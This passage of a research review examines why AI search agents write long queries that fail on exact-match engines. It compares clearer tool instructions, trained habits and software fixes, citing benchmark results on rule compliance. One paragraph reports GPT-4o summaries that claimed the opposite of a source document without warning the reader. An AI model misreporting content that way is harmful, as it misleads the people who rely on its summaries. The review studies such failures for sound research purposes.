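| GPT-5, nine tools | 18.1% | 22.5% | 10.0 → 7.0 |
| GPT-5, nine tools and full search | 21.8% | 27.8% | 9.3 → 6.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, nine tools | 3.1% | 9.7% | 4.1 → 2.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, nine tools and full search | 9.7% | 12.6% | 3.7 → 3.0 |

Accuracy rose in all four cases, and the agents needed fewer calls. Much of this gain probably came from agents choosing the right tool, since a full description shows which subject each tool covers. The figures don't show whether the agents also worded their queries differently.

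Hallinan and colleagues also point out that this approach is limited because some tools are hard to describe, even for the people who built them. They give search engines as an example, since nobody can predict how a complex ranking system will treat every query. Automatic rewriting sometimes lowered accuracy. Two existing methods reduced GPT-5's accuracy with full search from 21.8% to 15.8% and 17.1%. Exact matching is easier to describe. "Every word must occur in the text" describes the behaviour of an AND engine almost completely, so if clear instructions work for any search tool, they should work for this one.

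Rewriting tool descriptions helps less when missing information isn't the cause of the failures. In *AT-AT*, Ravichandran, Tripathi and colleagues (2026) had a coding agent read records of past failures and revise the tools involved. On a customer-service benchmark, a version that could edit only the descriptions made no significant difference in any of three areas, with success rates going from 52.2% to 51.3%, from 77.0% to 74.1% and from 29.5% to 31.2%. Most failures in the second area were reasoning errors by agents that already had the information they needed.

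The same method, again changing only the descriptions, had more effect on three sets of internal tools at Netflix. Tool calls fell by 24%, 29% and 33%. One set searches the company's engineering documents and code. Its new description explained that it doesn't cover live systems, and advised agents to use separate, focused searches for each part of a request and to avoid near-duplicate searches after finding nothing relevant. This advice is close to a query guideline, and it addresses the repetition that Ning and colleagues found in almost a third of steps. Calls to this tool set fell from 114 to 76, and the agent completed 8 of 11 test tasks, up from 6. With so few tasks, two extra successes could easily be luck. Ravichandran and colleagues didn't count near-duplicate searches, so the drop in calls is consistent with agents following the new advice but doesn't prove that they did.

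Another group of studies examines whether agents choose the right tool. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026) found that controlled changes to tool descriptions significantly affected which tool a model picked. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports that having a language model rewrite a description once achieved most of the possible improvement in tool choice, which suggests that further polishing adds little. These results don't settle whether clear instructions solve the problem, because a description may strongly affect which tool an agent chooses but have much less effect on the query it writes.

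*CodeCompass* (2026) comes closest to reporting a compliance rate under two prompts. Its coding agent had a tool for tracing dependencies between parts of a program. In one group of tasks, the agent used the tool in 30 of 35 trials (85.7%), and use increased after the researchers added a mandatory checklist to the end of the prompt. In another group, where the tool should also have been useful, the agent didn't use it in any of 30 trials. The improved prompt did not solve that problem, which the paper attributes to the model deciding that it could manage without the tool.

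The missing comparison for query wording would be simple to run. A researcher could give the *A-RAG* agent the same questions with three versions of its keyword tool: one with the full guideline, one that states only that matching is literal, and one that doesn't mention matching. The list field should stay the same, because it may shorten queries by itself. A program could then count the words in each keyword. If the share of keywords with three words or fewer rose sharply with the full guideline, the result would directly support this view. If the share barely changed, the agent's long queries would need another explanation.

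## The view that trained habits outlast instructions

Habit is one explanation for why agents keep writing long search queries despite a clear guideline. On this view, a model learns in training what a query usually looks like, and a guideline makes other queries more likely without erasing what the model learned. An agent told to "use at most three words" should then exceed the limit less often than an agent without the rule, but it should still do so sometimes, most often when its usual query would be much longer.

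If this is right, rewriting a rule that is already clear will help only a little, and a lasting fix has to change the model itself.

### How a rule and a habit compete

A language model writes a query one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every possible next token a score, based on all the text so far, and converts the scores into probabilities. The probability of a whole query is the product of the steps:

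$$P(w_1,\dots,w_n\mid c)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}P(w_t\mid c,\,w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

Here $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the query, ending with its closing quotation mark, and $c$ is everything before them. The guideline is only part of $c$, which also includes the user's question and any other rules in the system prompt.

In the bridge example, the competition might go like this:

1. The guideline raises the probability of a short query.
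2. The user's question supplies words that could easily go into the query. In the conversations that Amani and colleagues collected, about 80% of the terms in an agent's first queries had already occurred earlier in the conversation, and 30% in the user's latest message.
3. The model begins to fill in a field called `query`. In its training data, that name probably stood next to many full questions.
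4. After `cable corrosion inspection`, the model can close the quotation mark or continue. "Report" is a natural next word.
5. If it writes "report", that word becomes part of the context, and "explaining why" becomes a likely continuation.

The model conditions on all this text because that is how language models work, but how much each part contributes to an overlong query is a guess. For example, nobody seems to have tested whether renaming the `query` field shortens queries.

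A little arithmetic shows how a rule can have a large effect and still fail often. Adding a fixed amount to one token's score multiplies the odds of that token. Suppose the three-word rule multiplies the odds of stopping after the third word by 20:

| Chance of stopping after three words without the rule | With the rule |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 51% |
| 30% | 90% |
| 60% | 97% |

The numbers are invented, and a real rule's effect would vary with context. But the rule is equally clear in all three rows, and the agent with the strongest habit still breaks it about half the time.

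*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) looked for this kind of competition inside Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model whose internals researchers can inspect. It studied requests such as naming the capital of France without using the word "Paris". The model's tendency to say the forbidden word came from patterns learned in training and was present before the prohibition. The prohibition lowered the word's probability when the model obeyed, but much less or not at all when it failed. This is direct evidence for the mechanism, but only in one model and for forbidden words. A length limit may work differently because it doesn't name the unwanted words.

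Similar conflicts occur in other tasks. *Inverse IFEval* (2025), a benchmark of instructions that go against training conventions, reports that models often use bullet points when told not to. *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following* (2026) gives the example of models that choose the correct answer to a multiple-choice question when told not to. In *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026), GPT-4o was explicitly told to report only what a document stated, yet some of its summaries claimed the exact opposite, with no warning to the reader. The paper's explanation is that priorities from alignment training, the stage that shapes a model's values and manners, override the instruction as the model writes.

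Those summaries describe selected failures, so they don't show how common the problem is. None of these cases involves search. A model's tendency to write long queries may be much weaker than its tendency to answer "Paris" or correct a falsehood, and a clear rule would override a weak habit.

### Where the habit could come from

Some of the habit may come from ordinary text, which contains many questions people typed into search boxes and forums. This is plausible but hard to test. A more specific possible cause is the way developers train search agents.

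Many of these agents are trained by reinforcement learning. The model tries a question several times with a search tool, and training makes the choices in its successful attempts more likely. The tool often searches Wikipedia by dense retrieval, a method that tolerates long queries. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, describe one copy of Wikipedia from 2018 as widely used for this purpose. In one of their training prompts, the tool description mentions an "embedding service" and the parameter description asks for "fully-formed semantic queries". An agent that follows this prompt through thousands of practice questions is obeying its instructions, but also practising the kind of query that an AND engine handles worst.

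The usual reward does little to discourage this. In the simplest method that Zhao and colleagues tested, Search-R1, an attempt normally earns 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the rewards of the other attempts at the same question:

$$\hat{A}_i=\frac{r_i-\text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If four of eight attempts are correct, each correct attempt gets +1 and each wrong one gets −1. Every token the model wrote in an attempt, including those in its queries, gets that attempt's value. A rambling query in a successful attempt therefore gets the same credit as the correct answer, and a short query gets no extra credit.

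Training can even reward searches that could not have found the evidence. Zhao and colleagues report that 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions depended on documents missing from the 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The model still answered 1,697 of these correctly at least once, probably from memory. For 831 of them, every attempt was correct, so training had no basis for preferring one attempt over another. For the other 866, only some attempts were correct, and training made the queries in those attempts more likely, even though no query could have retrieved the missing documents.

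They also checked whether training had improved the queries. They gave the untrained model the same search history as the trained one, had it write the next query, and measured how many of the needed documents each query found:

| Training method | Untrained model | Trained model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 41.7% | 37.2% |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6% | 39.8% |
| IGPO | 43.6% | 43.1% |
| GiGPO | 40.0% | 49.6% |

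Three of the four methods made the queries slightly or clearly worse, even for the engine the agent had trained on. The exception, GiGPO, credits individual steps separately by comparing what the model did in similar situations. So the choice of reward affects the quality of an agent's queries. But Zhao and colleagues did not report query length, so their results don't show that training on dense retrieval makes queries longer.

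### Quotation marks and the number of searches

Rousseau, Damnati and Béchet (2026) looked at how agents with different training word their queries in *DeepStress*. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one document for each query, which let them control whether the documents were relevant, accurate and from a source that looked trustworthy. They ran 12 agent systems on 400 questions and, among other things, counted queries with a quoted phrase, which many search engines treat as a demand for an exact match.

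SpiqaDR, a small agent trained on a dense index of machine-learning papers, almost never used quotation marks. Rousseau and colleagues consider this consistent with its training, since dense retrieval does not treat quotation marks as a search operator. OpenAI's gpt-5-nano used them in about 30% of its queries when the documents were good and in about 50% when every document was irrelevant.

The contrast fits the habit view, but other explanations are possible. SpiqaDR may have imitated the example search in its system prompt, a 16-word question about reinforcement learning. The two agents also have different underlying models. ASearcher, another agent in the study, often used quotation marks, although this version was built to search a local collection rather than the web. If that collection used dense retrieval, ASearcher would be a counterexample to the habit view. Rousseau and colleagues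 call this part of their work exploratory.

The increase in gpt-5-nano's use of quotation marks suggests that habits can respond to results. The model's one-sentence system prompt told it to search online and didn't mention quotation marks, so it probably learned the technique in training. The technique could not have worked here, because the simulator wrote about an unrelated question whatever the agent typed. On a real search engine, quoting a phrase is a reasonable response to irrelevant results, but it is usually a mistake after an empty result because it makes the search stricter.

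A cleaner test would train two copies of one model on the same questions, one with a dense engine and one with an AND engine, and then compare their queries on the AND engine. The nearest published experiment measured the number of tool calls instead of the wording. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *InfoAgent*, trained Qwen3-14B either with a dense Wikipedia retriever or with a web search tool they had built. They then tested the agents on BrowseComp, a set of questions that usually require long searches:

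| Tool in training | Tool in the test | Average tool calls | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia retriever | Wikipedia retriever | 18.1 | 1.0% |
| Wikipedia retriever | Web tool | 20.0 | 6.7% |
| Web tool | Web tool | 33.5 | 10.0% |

When the agent that had trained on Wikipedia received the web tool, it made only about two more calls per question, which closed 12% of the gap to the agent that had trained with the web tool. It also made far fewer calls than the other agent on two Chinese benchmarks. The training tool therefore had a lasting effect on how much the agent searched. But nobody had instructed the agent to search more, so the experiment shows that the habit outlasted a change of tool, not that it would outlast an instruction.

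### Three models swap instructions

Amani and colleagues tested instructions more directly by giving three OpenAI models one another's rules on when to search the web. The rules came from published copies of the models' system prompts, which outsiders had reverse-engineered. The researchers put the rules into a common layout and supplied them as developer prompts, the channel for an operator's instructions. Under each set of rules, each model received the same 1,000 user messages from real ChatGPT conversations. Half of the messages had originally led to a search.

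The table shows how many of the 1,000 messages led to a search:

| Model | With GPT-5.3-chat's instructions | With GPT-4.1-mini's instructions | With o4-mini's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o4-mini | 478 | 640 | 634 (own) |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 407 | 417 (own) | 440 |
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 (own) | 145 | 169 |

Under their own instructions, o4-mini searched on 634 messages and GPT-5.3-chat on 140, a gap of 494. When o4-mini was given GPT-5.3-chat's instructions, it searched on 156 fewer messages, which closed about 32% of the gap. When GPT-5.3-chat was given o4-mini's instructions, it searched on 29 more, which closed about 6%. GPT-4.1-mini's instructions didn't reduce o4-mini's searches, although GPT-4.1-mini searched much less than o4-mini.

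Changing the instructions never shifted a model's message count by more than 162. Switching from GPT-5.3-chat to o4-mini under the same instructions added between 338 and 495 messages. Amani and colleagues conclude that both factors matter but that the model's own decisions dominate.

The habit view predicts this, but the models may have been following their instructions. The instructions for o4-mini require a search whenever the model is even "remotely uncertain" that its knowledge is current and complete. Under that rule, GPT-5.3-chat searched on only 17% of messages. If it was rarely uncertain, it could have followed the rule and still seldom searched. A three-word limit leaves much less to the model's judgement, so it might be better at overriding a habit.

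The experiment also covers when models search, but not how they word their queries. The reverse-engineered text may differ from OpenAI's real instructions. No model ran without search instructions, so the table shows the effect of swapping one set for another, but not how much each set changed the model's default behavior.

### Training the model to obey, or to search

One objection to the habit view is that obedience is also a trained habit. After a model has learned to predict text, developers fine-tune it on examples of instructions with good responses, and often on human feedback. They could include many examples in which a tool's rule conflicts with the model's usual query. In the earlier arithmetic, this would increase the rule's effect without changing the habit. If the rule multiplied the odds of stopping by 200 instead of 20, the agent with a 5% starting chance would stop after the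 third word 91% of the time.

The reply is sound but limited. A habit that persists despite instructions in one model may not do so in its successor, so test results from older models can't establish a permanent limit. The mechanism doesn't make habits stronger than instructions in general.

Published work on search has mostly taken another route, which is to train models to write queries that suit a particular engine. Jiang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *DeepRetrieval*, did this for PubMed, a database of medical literature, among other engines. Their model reads a request, reasons about it and writes a Boolean query. The program runs the query on PubMed and rewards the model according to how many of the known relevant papers it found, with an added reward for the correct output format. No one shows the model a correct query. Training maximises the reward $r$ minus a penalty for moving away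 from the original model:

$$r(q,q')-\beta\log\frac{\pi(q'\mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(q'\mid q)}$$

Here $q$ is the user's request and $q'$ is the query the model writes. The fraction compares the query's probability under the model in training, $\pi$, with its probability under the original model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. A query that has become 100 times more likely incurs a penalty of $4.6\beta$, where $\beta$ scales the penalty. This gives old habits some protection, because a new kind of query has to find enough extra papers to outweigh the penalty.

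The gains were large. The table gives the share of relevant papers within the first 3,000 results:

| Who wrote the PubMed query | Relevant papers found |
| --- | --- |
| The user's request, unchanged | 10.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, before training | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o | 17.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20.9% |
| Best earlier system, trained on example queries | 24.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, after training | 65.1% |

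The larger models in this comparison are now old, and current ones would probably do better without special training. The cause of the gain is also uncertain. The small model may have had a habit of writing unsuitable queries or just not have known how to search PubMed, and training would fix either problem.

Results with BM25 show more clearly that a model's usual way of rewriting questions can make search worse. On HotpotQA, the original questions scored 61.1 out of 100 on NDCG@10, a measure of the quality of the first ten results. Rewriting by the untrained model reduced the score to 48.3, and training raised it to 63.1. On a general set of MS MARCO questions, the three scores were 44.8, 23.0 and 53.1. *QueStER* (2025) likewise uses reinforcement learning to train a model to write keyword queries for BM25, rewarding it for the quality of the results.

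Rewarding a model for good results doesn't necessarily lead it to write short queries. When Jiang and colleagues trained the model to write PubMed queries without reasoning first, it tended to keep expanding them indiscriminately. It found 51.9% of the relevant papers, compared with 65.1% when it reasoned first.

### Learning to narrow a Boolean search

The closest match to a strict engine comes from patent searching. In *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback*, Kawano, Marusaki and colleagues (2026) used 38,397 published search reports from the Japan Patent Office. Each report lists a professional's Boolean queries, line by line, and the earlier patent documents they led to. A model received the text of a new patent application and wrote a similar series of queries before seeing any results. The researchers then ran the queries and recorded the smallest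 set of results that contained each document the professional had cited. The size of the set matters because a citation is useful among 40 results but practically lost among 10,000.

Models given only a prompt rarely made syntax errors, and Qwen3.5-9B found slightly more of the citations than the professionals did. But its queries were too broad, unlike the twelve-word bridge query, which was too narrow, so the citations usually came back in very large sets of results. Models therefore don't overload searches with words on every engine. They may do so only when the text box looks like ordinary web search.

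Adding example searches to the prompt lowered the share of citations found from 97.4% to 78.5% for Qwen3.5-9B and from 85.3% to 55.3% for a larger Qwen model. It raised the share from 82.0% to 88.0% for GPT-5.4-mini, but the typical set also got larger. Kawano and colleagues suggest that the models copied the form of the example queries without learning the method behind them.

Their training first had the model imitate the professionals' searches and then rewarded it for narrowing. A result set of $h$ documents has the value

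$$s(h)=\frac{1}{1+(h/100)^2}$$

A query line earns credit only if it keeps a citation that an earlier line found and returns it in a smaller set. Suppose the first line returns 400 documents, including the wanted one, and the next returns 50 that still include it. The value rises from 0.06 to 0.80, so the second line earns 0.74. If the second line had dropped the document, it would have earned nothing. Unlike a reward for the final answer, this reward distinguishes useful narrowing from narrowing that empties the list.

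| Who wrote the searches | Citations found | Citations found in a set of under 100 | Median smallest set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Professionals | 96.6% | 28.2% | 282 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with a prompt only | 97.4% | 10.5% | 995 |
| The same model after imitation | 79.8% | 14.0% | 768 |
| After repeated training on narrowing | 87.5% | 55.1% | 48.5 |
| After repeated training on a score for the whole search | 99.2% | 44.3% | 129.5 |

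Imitation alone helped little and lost many citations. The improvement came mainly from the engine's feedback, and the two rewards led to different compromises between finding every document and keeping the sets small. On this task, training improved the model's searching far more than the prompts did. But Kawano and colleagues did not test whether the trained model would follow a new rule, such as a limit on the number of terms.

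Many operators also can't use this remedy. It requires access to the model's weights, a search engine that can run thousands of practice queries, and questions for which the relevant documents are known. Operators who rent a closed model usually can't access its weights. And if habits carry over from one tool to the next, as the number of tool calls did in the experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a model trained for one strict engine may bring the wrong habits to another.

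## The view that better tools and repeated searches should do the work

Operators who can't retrain a model can still change the software around it. The twelve-word bridge query fails because the agent's wording doesn't suit the search engine, and on this view the engine is easier to change than the wording. A program can block every long query, while a three-word rule in a prompt only makes long queries less likely. The program also keeps working when the operator switches models.

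The other argument for this view is that an agent can search again, so one bad query should do little harm if the agent notices the failure and tries something else.

### A list of short terms

The keyword tool of Du and colleagues takes a list of keywords. With a similar field, an agent looking for the bridge memo might write:

`{"terms": ["corrosion", "bridge", "crossing"]}`

The program can treat the items as alternatives, so missing one of the words no longer rules the memo out. But requiring a plain list controls only the format of the terms, so `{"terms": ["why is the bridge shut"]}` is also valid.

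Parallel, which sells web search to agent developers, also uses a list. In *Search API Best Practices*, Parallel asks for one to five keyword queries of three to six words each, along with a plain-language description of the goal. In its published tool definition for agents, the word count appears only in the field's description, as a guideline. Parallel warns developers who evaluate its service that the most common mistake is to send the raw question both as the goal and as the only keyword query. An agent could make the same mistake, and the list wouldn't prevent it.

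A stricter format would. Anthropic's *Strict tool use* explains that strict mode acts on the model's choice of tokens, allowing only those that fit the declared format. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, that format can't include a maximum number of characters or list items, but it can include simple patterns. A developer could probably limit each term to three words with this one:

`^\w+( \w+){0,2}$`

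It requires one word and allows up to two more, each after a single space. After three words, the model can only lengthen the last one or close the quotation mark, so the chance of a fourth word is zero, however strong the model's habit.

The pattern keeps the query short, but the query may still be bad. A model that starts on its usual bridge query would have to stop at `cable corrosion inspection`, and the memo doesn't contain "inspection". The model could also write `bridge_closure_cause_report`, which the pattern counts as one word. The pattern also blocks some good searches, such as those for part numbers with hyphens.

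Developers who prefer a simple character limit get a weaker constraint. Anthropic's helper software removes the unsupported limit from the format and adds it to the field's description, where the model reads it as a guideline. Some versions then check the model's output against the limit.

### A hard limit on length

Tavily, another web search service for agents, rejects every query over 400 characters. Tavily's *Optimizing Your Query* gives an example of what it wants to discourage, a single query about fourteen aspects of "company ABC" and its competitors. It recommends separate searches instead, such as "Financial performance of company ABC." A query that is too long gets this response:

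`{"detail": {"error": "Query is too long. Max query length is 400 characters."}}`

This guarantees that an agent can't paste a long prompt into the search box. It would do nothing for an AND engine, since the bridge query has only 81 characters. Suppose the engineering department sets its own limit at 30:

| Query | Characters | With the limit | Would it find the memo on an AND engine? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
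| The twelve-word bridge query | 81 | Rejected | No |
| `cable corrosion at the north anchorage` | 38 | Rejected | Yes |
| `bridge closure cause` | 20 | Accepted | No |
| `cable corrosion` | 15 | Accepted | Yes |

The limit blocks one query that would have worked and accepts another that fails. It keeps queries short, but the agent still has to choose the right words.

### An error message that names the next call

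A rejection helps only if the model can read the reason for it, and under the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standard it couldn't always do so. Some servers reported invalid arguments as connection faults, and the program running the agent kept those messages from the model. MCP's *Input validation errors as tool execution errors* gives an example from Cursor, a coding tool. When a user gave a date without a year, Cursor typically sent a flight-booking tool a date in 2024, which the tool rejected because it was in the past. Cursor then repeated the same request three times because the model had not been told what was wrong. The standard now classifies such errors as results that go back to the model.

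For an empty search result, the developer has to write the message. After the bridge query, it could be:

`No text contains all 12 words. 4 texts contain "cable" and "corrosion". Call search_files again with those two words.`

In *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested how much the wording of error messages matters. They replayed tasks up to a tool call, made the call fail, and let five OpenAI models continue from the same point with different error messages. The 168 scenarios covered seven types of failure, but none was a badly worded search, so the results concern tool use in general.

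When the agent's own call was faulty, for example because it lacked a required field, agents recovered about as often after a bare "Operation failed." as after precise advice. The wording of the error message mattered far more when the cause lay outside the call. After a rate limit, where a service temporarily refuses further calls, agents completed 6% of the tasks when told "Wait before retrying." and 88% when the message named the call to repeat.

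Advice that the agent can't follow may be worse than none. When a login had expired, GPT-6 Astra recovered in 75% of trials if the error message gave only the cause. When the message also recommended a terminal command, which the agent couldn't run, it recovered in only 6%, even though it had a login tool. A search tool that returns "Ask the archive staff" when it finds nothing might stop an agent in the same way.

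A zero-hit query doesn't fit neatly into either group. The agent's call is at fault, but the agent can't tell from the twelve words that the memo's author wrote "crossing". I expect a message to help more here than it did with missing fields, but Xu and Wu's experiment can't confirm that.

The position of a message matters as well as its wording. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, tested 13 open models and found that moving the same feedback to a different place in the conversation could change what a model did next. One version left the failed call in the conversation and added a note with a sentence of advice as a new user message. On ToolMaze, a benchmark in which tools fail on purpose, this raised success on explicit errors by 14.2 percentage points for models with 7–8 billion parameters and by 10.5 for models with 32–70 billion. On a second benchmark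 it made no measurable difference. A search tool's developer writes the message but usually doesn't control where the agent's software puts it.

### Dropping words automatically

If a program can work out that `cable corrosion` would find something, it can also run that search itself. Algolia, a search service used by online shops, offers this as an option that is off by default. Algolia's *Improve results by removing less-important words* describes several ways to loosen a query that finds nothing. The table applies them to the bridge query, in a collection that holds only the memo and the traffic notice:

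| Setting | Algolia's example | Where the bridge query ends up | What it finds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drop words from the end | `iphone 5 32gb` → `iphone 5` → `iphone` | `cable corrosion` | The memo |
| Drop words from the start | `sparkly blue iPhone cases` → `blue iPhone cases` → `iPhone cases` → `cases` | `the bridge was closed to traffic` | The notice |
| Make every word optional | `blue iPhone cases` also finds blue towels and camera cases | All twelve words, any of which may match | Both |

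Relaxation makes an empty result much less likely, but the program may drop words that matter. Dropping words from the start of the query leaves the agent with a plausible text about a closed bridge, and the agent might tell the user that the road surface was to blame. An empty list would have been safer, and it can be the right answer, for instance when someone searches for a part number that the files don't contain. A tool that relaxes queries should therefore report which words it dropped.

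*Search, Inspect, Fetch* (2026) describes a method that doesn't depend on word order. When a query with several conditions finds nothing, its Boolean search system, Sieve, returns partial matches, starting with those that meet the most conditions. If there are no partial matches either, it ranks the whole collection with an approximate version of BM25. Sieve routinely used these fallbacks, which handled between 36.8% and 53.7% of its search calls.

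### An engine that accepts plain language

The most thorough change is to replace the strict engine with one that suits the agent's usual wording. A call could then look like this:

`{"objective": "Find out why the bridge is shut. Prefer internal memos to traffic notices."}`

Parallel's service has such a field, which holds up to 5,000 characters. A dense engine would also accept the sentence and return results for any wording, but the nearest text may not answer the question, and a search for one part number may return a similar one. Parallel doesn't rely on the description alone, since its current interface rejects requests without a keyword query.

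### The case for a simple, predictable tool

Doug Turnbull, a search engineer, also wants to leave the model alone, but he argues against making the tool more tolerant. Conventional search software interprets the query, retrieves candidates and reorders them, often to suit what human users usually click. Turnbull thinks this makes it hard for an agent to work out why a query succeeded or failed. If a simple tool responds predictably to each change in the query, the agent can learn how it behaves and adjust.

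When a tool automatically relaxes a query by dropping words, an agent that types twelve words and gets the memo has no reason to use fewer next time, unless the tool reports that it dropped ten. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) makes a similar case for Boolean search. When an agent adds or removes a condition, the set of eligible texts changes accordingly, so the agent can start with a broad search and switch to exact phrases once it knows which ones matter.

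In October 2025, Turnbull tested the idea on product search. He gave GPT-5 a plain BM25 tool whose description warned "Do not expect synonyms" and told the model that it had to work out the user's intent and reword the query itself. The comparison was the same kind of BM25 search without an agent. On 100 queries from each dataset, the scores for ranking quality were:

| Dataset | BM25 alone | GPT-5 with the BM25 tool |
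| --- | --- | --- |
| Furniture from the retailer Wayfair | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| Amazon products | 0.30 | 0.39 |

The gains are substantial, but they don't show that the agent learned from its results. GPT-5 also read and ranked the products, guided by examples of human relevance judgements in its prompt, while plain BM25 had neither advantage. The tool description was a clear guideline, so the test also fits the view that good instructions solve the problem. With BM25, the agent also seldom had to recover from an empty list.

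### When agents search only once

Turnbull's own later tests weakened the learning argument. In April 2026, he reported that agents on the Amazon dataset mostly called each search tool about once. They interpreted the request, sent one query, retrieved up to 20 products and ranked them. GPT-5-mini with a BM25 tool still scored 0.385, against 0.289 for BM25 alone. Because the agents sent so few second queries, most of that gain must have come from the wording of the first query or from the ranking.

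In one of the exceptions, a search for `pvc coupler` returned mainly connectors for network cables, and the agent tried again with `PVC pipe coupler`. Turnbull had hoped for this kind of adjustment, and it was sensible on BM25. But adding a word is the wrong response to an empty result on an AND engine.

Turnbull suspects that general-purpose models treat every search tool like web search, where one query usually brings good results. If so, their training discourages the repeated searches that this view relies on. However, an empty list is a much clearer sign of failure than a page of mediocre products, so agents may retry more often on a strict engine than they did in his tests.

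Agents also have to recognise a bad result. On the short factual questions of MS MARCO, Turnbull found that letting an agent run the searches did not improve on a dense retriever. The retriever had the advantage of being trained on the same collection. But he also points out that an agent can judge whether a chair is ugly more easily than whether a passage correctly answers a question it can't answer itself.

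Even an agent that keeps searching needs to change its queries in the right way. Under the assumptions of the earlier estimate, and if each query's chance of success is independent, one three-word query finds a given relevant text 34% of the time and three find it 72% of the time. Three twelve-word queries find it only 4% of the time. Near-repeats, which were common in the log that Ning and colleagues analysed, are not independent, so they add less than independent queries would.

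The software around the agent can force it to vary its searches. Turnbull's program kept prompting GPT-5-mini until it had made at least four searches, and rejected queries that were too similar to earlier ones. With both BM25 and dense search available, the average score rose from 0.410 to 0.431, a small gain for the extra searches, although the median rose more, from 0.374 to 0.426.

Turnbull has also built an agent that saves each query with a judgment of its results, so it can look them up in later tasks. For "ugliest chair in the catalog", it recorded `cow print chair` as good and `skull chair` as bad. This could let an agent learn even if it searches only once per task, but he hasn't measured whether it improves the results.

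For an AND engine, the program can apply a stricter check than similarity. If a query finds nothing, the program can reject any later query that contains all of its words without running it, because that query will also find nothing. The agent then has to drop or replace at least one word, but the check doesn't identify which one. In the bridge query, the agent would have to remove several words to find the memo.

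## How often agents obey tool-use rules in benchmark tests

A program that blocks bad queries is most useful if agents often break the rules in their prompts. How often they break them depends heavily on how many they have to follow at once. In the test most similar to a three-word limit, one of the best models of 2025 obeyed word-count rules in 94% of its tool calls. But in a 2026 test with about seven kinds of rule per task, every model broke at least one rule in more than half of the tasks.

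None of these tests includes a rule about search keywords, so they are indirect evidence about query wording. Most cover tool use in general, and a few cover writing or coding.

### Rules in parameter descriptions

Skripko (2025), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation in Function Calling for Large Language Models*, tested whether models obey rules written in the description of a single parameter, one of the places where *A-RAG* states its three-word limit. The benchmark, IFEval-FC, has 750 cases. In each, the model receives a request in ordinary language and one tool, which has a rule attached to one of its text fields. GPT-5 wrote the requests without seeing the rules, so the model itself has to adapt the user's wording to fit the rule. A program then checks whether the value the model enters obeys the rule.

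There are 15 kinds of rule, with 50 cases each. Three of them resemble guidelines for exact-match search:

| Model | Number of words | Required or banned words | Value in quotation marks | Average of all 15 kinds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 3 | 0% | 50% | 62% | 36% |
| GPT-4o | 72% | 74% | 18% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 94% | 80% | 70% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 with reasoning | 96% | 90% | 62% | 72% |
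| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 82% | 94% | 88% | 78% |
| o4-mini, low reasoning | 78% | 98% | 56% | 80% |

Opus 4.1 obeyed the word-count rules in 47 of 50 cases, which suggests that clear instructions can help. Haiku 3, the oldest Claude model in the test, never obeyed them, so probably few values met the rules by accident. Newer models have since replaced every model in the table, and a current one may well do better.

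The other columns show that a clear rule isn't always enough. Opus 4.1 obeyed only 8% of the rules about spacing, although they were in the same place as the word-count rules and just as easy for a program to check. Some of these failures probably reflect a lack of ability. For instance, Opus 4.1 obeyed 28% of the rules about how often a letter may occur, but 54% when it reasoned first. GPT-4o can certainly type quotation marks, but it left them out or misplaced them in 82% of the cases that required them, so a trained habit is a plausible explanation there.

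The scores could understate or overstate how often agents obey tool-use rules in ordinary use. Skripko removed kinds of rule that nearly every model obeyed, such as writing in capitals, and tasks that were easy for a group of models, which lowers the scores. But each model had only one tool, one added rule and one call to make. A search agent has more to keep track of and usually makes several calls, each of which is another chance to break the rule.

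### Seven kinds of rule at once

Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CCTU*, tested nine models on 200 tasks, each of which combines a question with rules about how to answer it. The rules come in 12 kinds:

| What the rules restrict | Kinds of rule |
| --- | --- |
| Resources | Number of rounds; total number of tool calls; number of calls to a particular tool |
| Order of work | Which tool must come first; which tools must run together; how many calls may run at once |
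| Use of the tools | Only existing tools and parameters; no missing required parameters; the right type of value |
| Final answer | Length; format; required content |

Each task has between 4 and 12 kinds of rules, with an average of seven. In one task, the agent must work out whether a monument is older than the telephone. Its system prompt allows at most 20 rounds and only one call to the tool that identifies philosophers. That call must come before any call to the tool for historical figures, and the final answer must end with a full stop.

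After every step, a program checked whether the agent had followed the rules. An agent that broke a rule received an explanation of the violation and a request to correct it. A language model, Qwen3-32B, had added the rules to existing tasks and written the checking code. Computer science students then reviewed every case and had to revise 21% of the tasks and 27% of the code.

The stricter of the two scores counts a task only if the agent answered correctly and never broke a rule. The more lenient one also counts tasks in which the agent corrected every violation. These are the results for six of the nine models:

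| Model | No violations, with reasoning | No violations, without reasoning | Violations corrected, with reasoning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 18.2% | 16.0% | 24.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 15.5% | 34.2% |
| Seed-2.0-Pro | 14.8% | 10.0% | 20.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 10.5% | 10.2% | 19.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.0% | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 7.7% | 10.7% | 21.3% |

GPT-5.2 had the best strict score, and the nine models with reasoning had a median of 10.7%. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models than the top two in the table.

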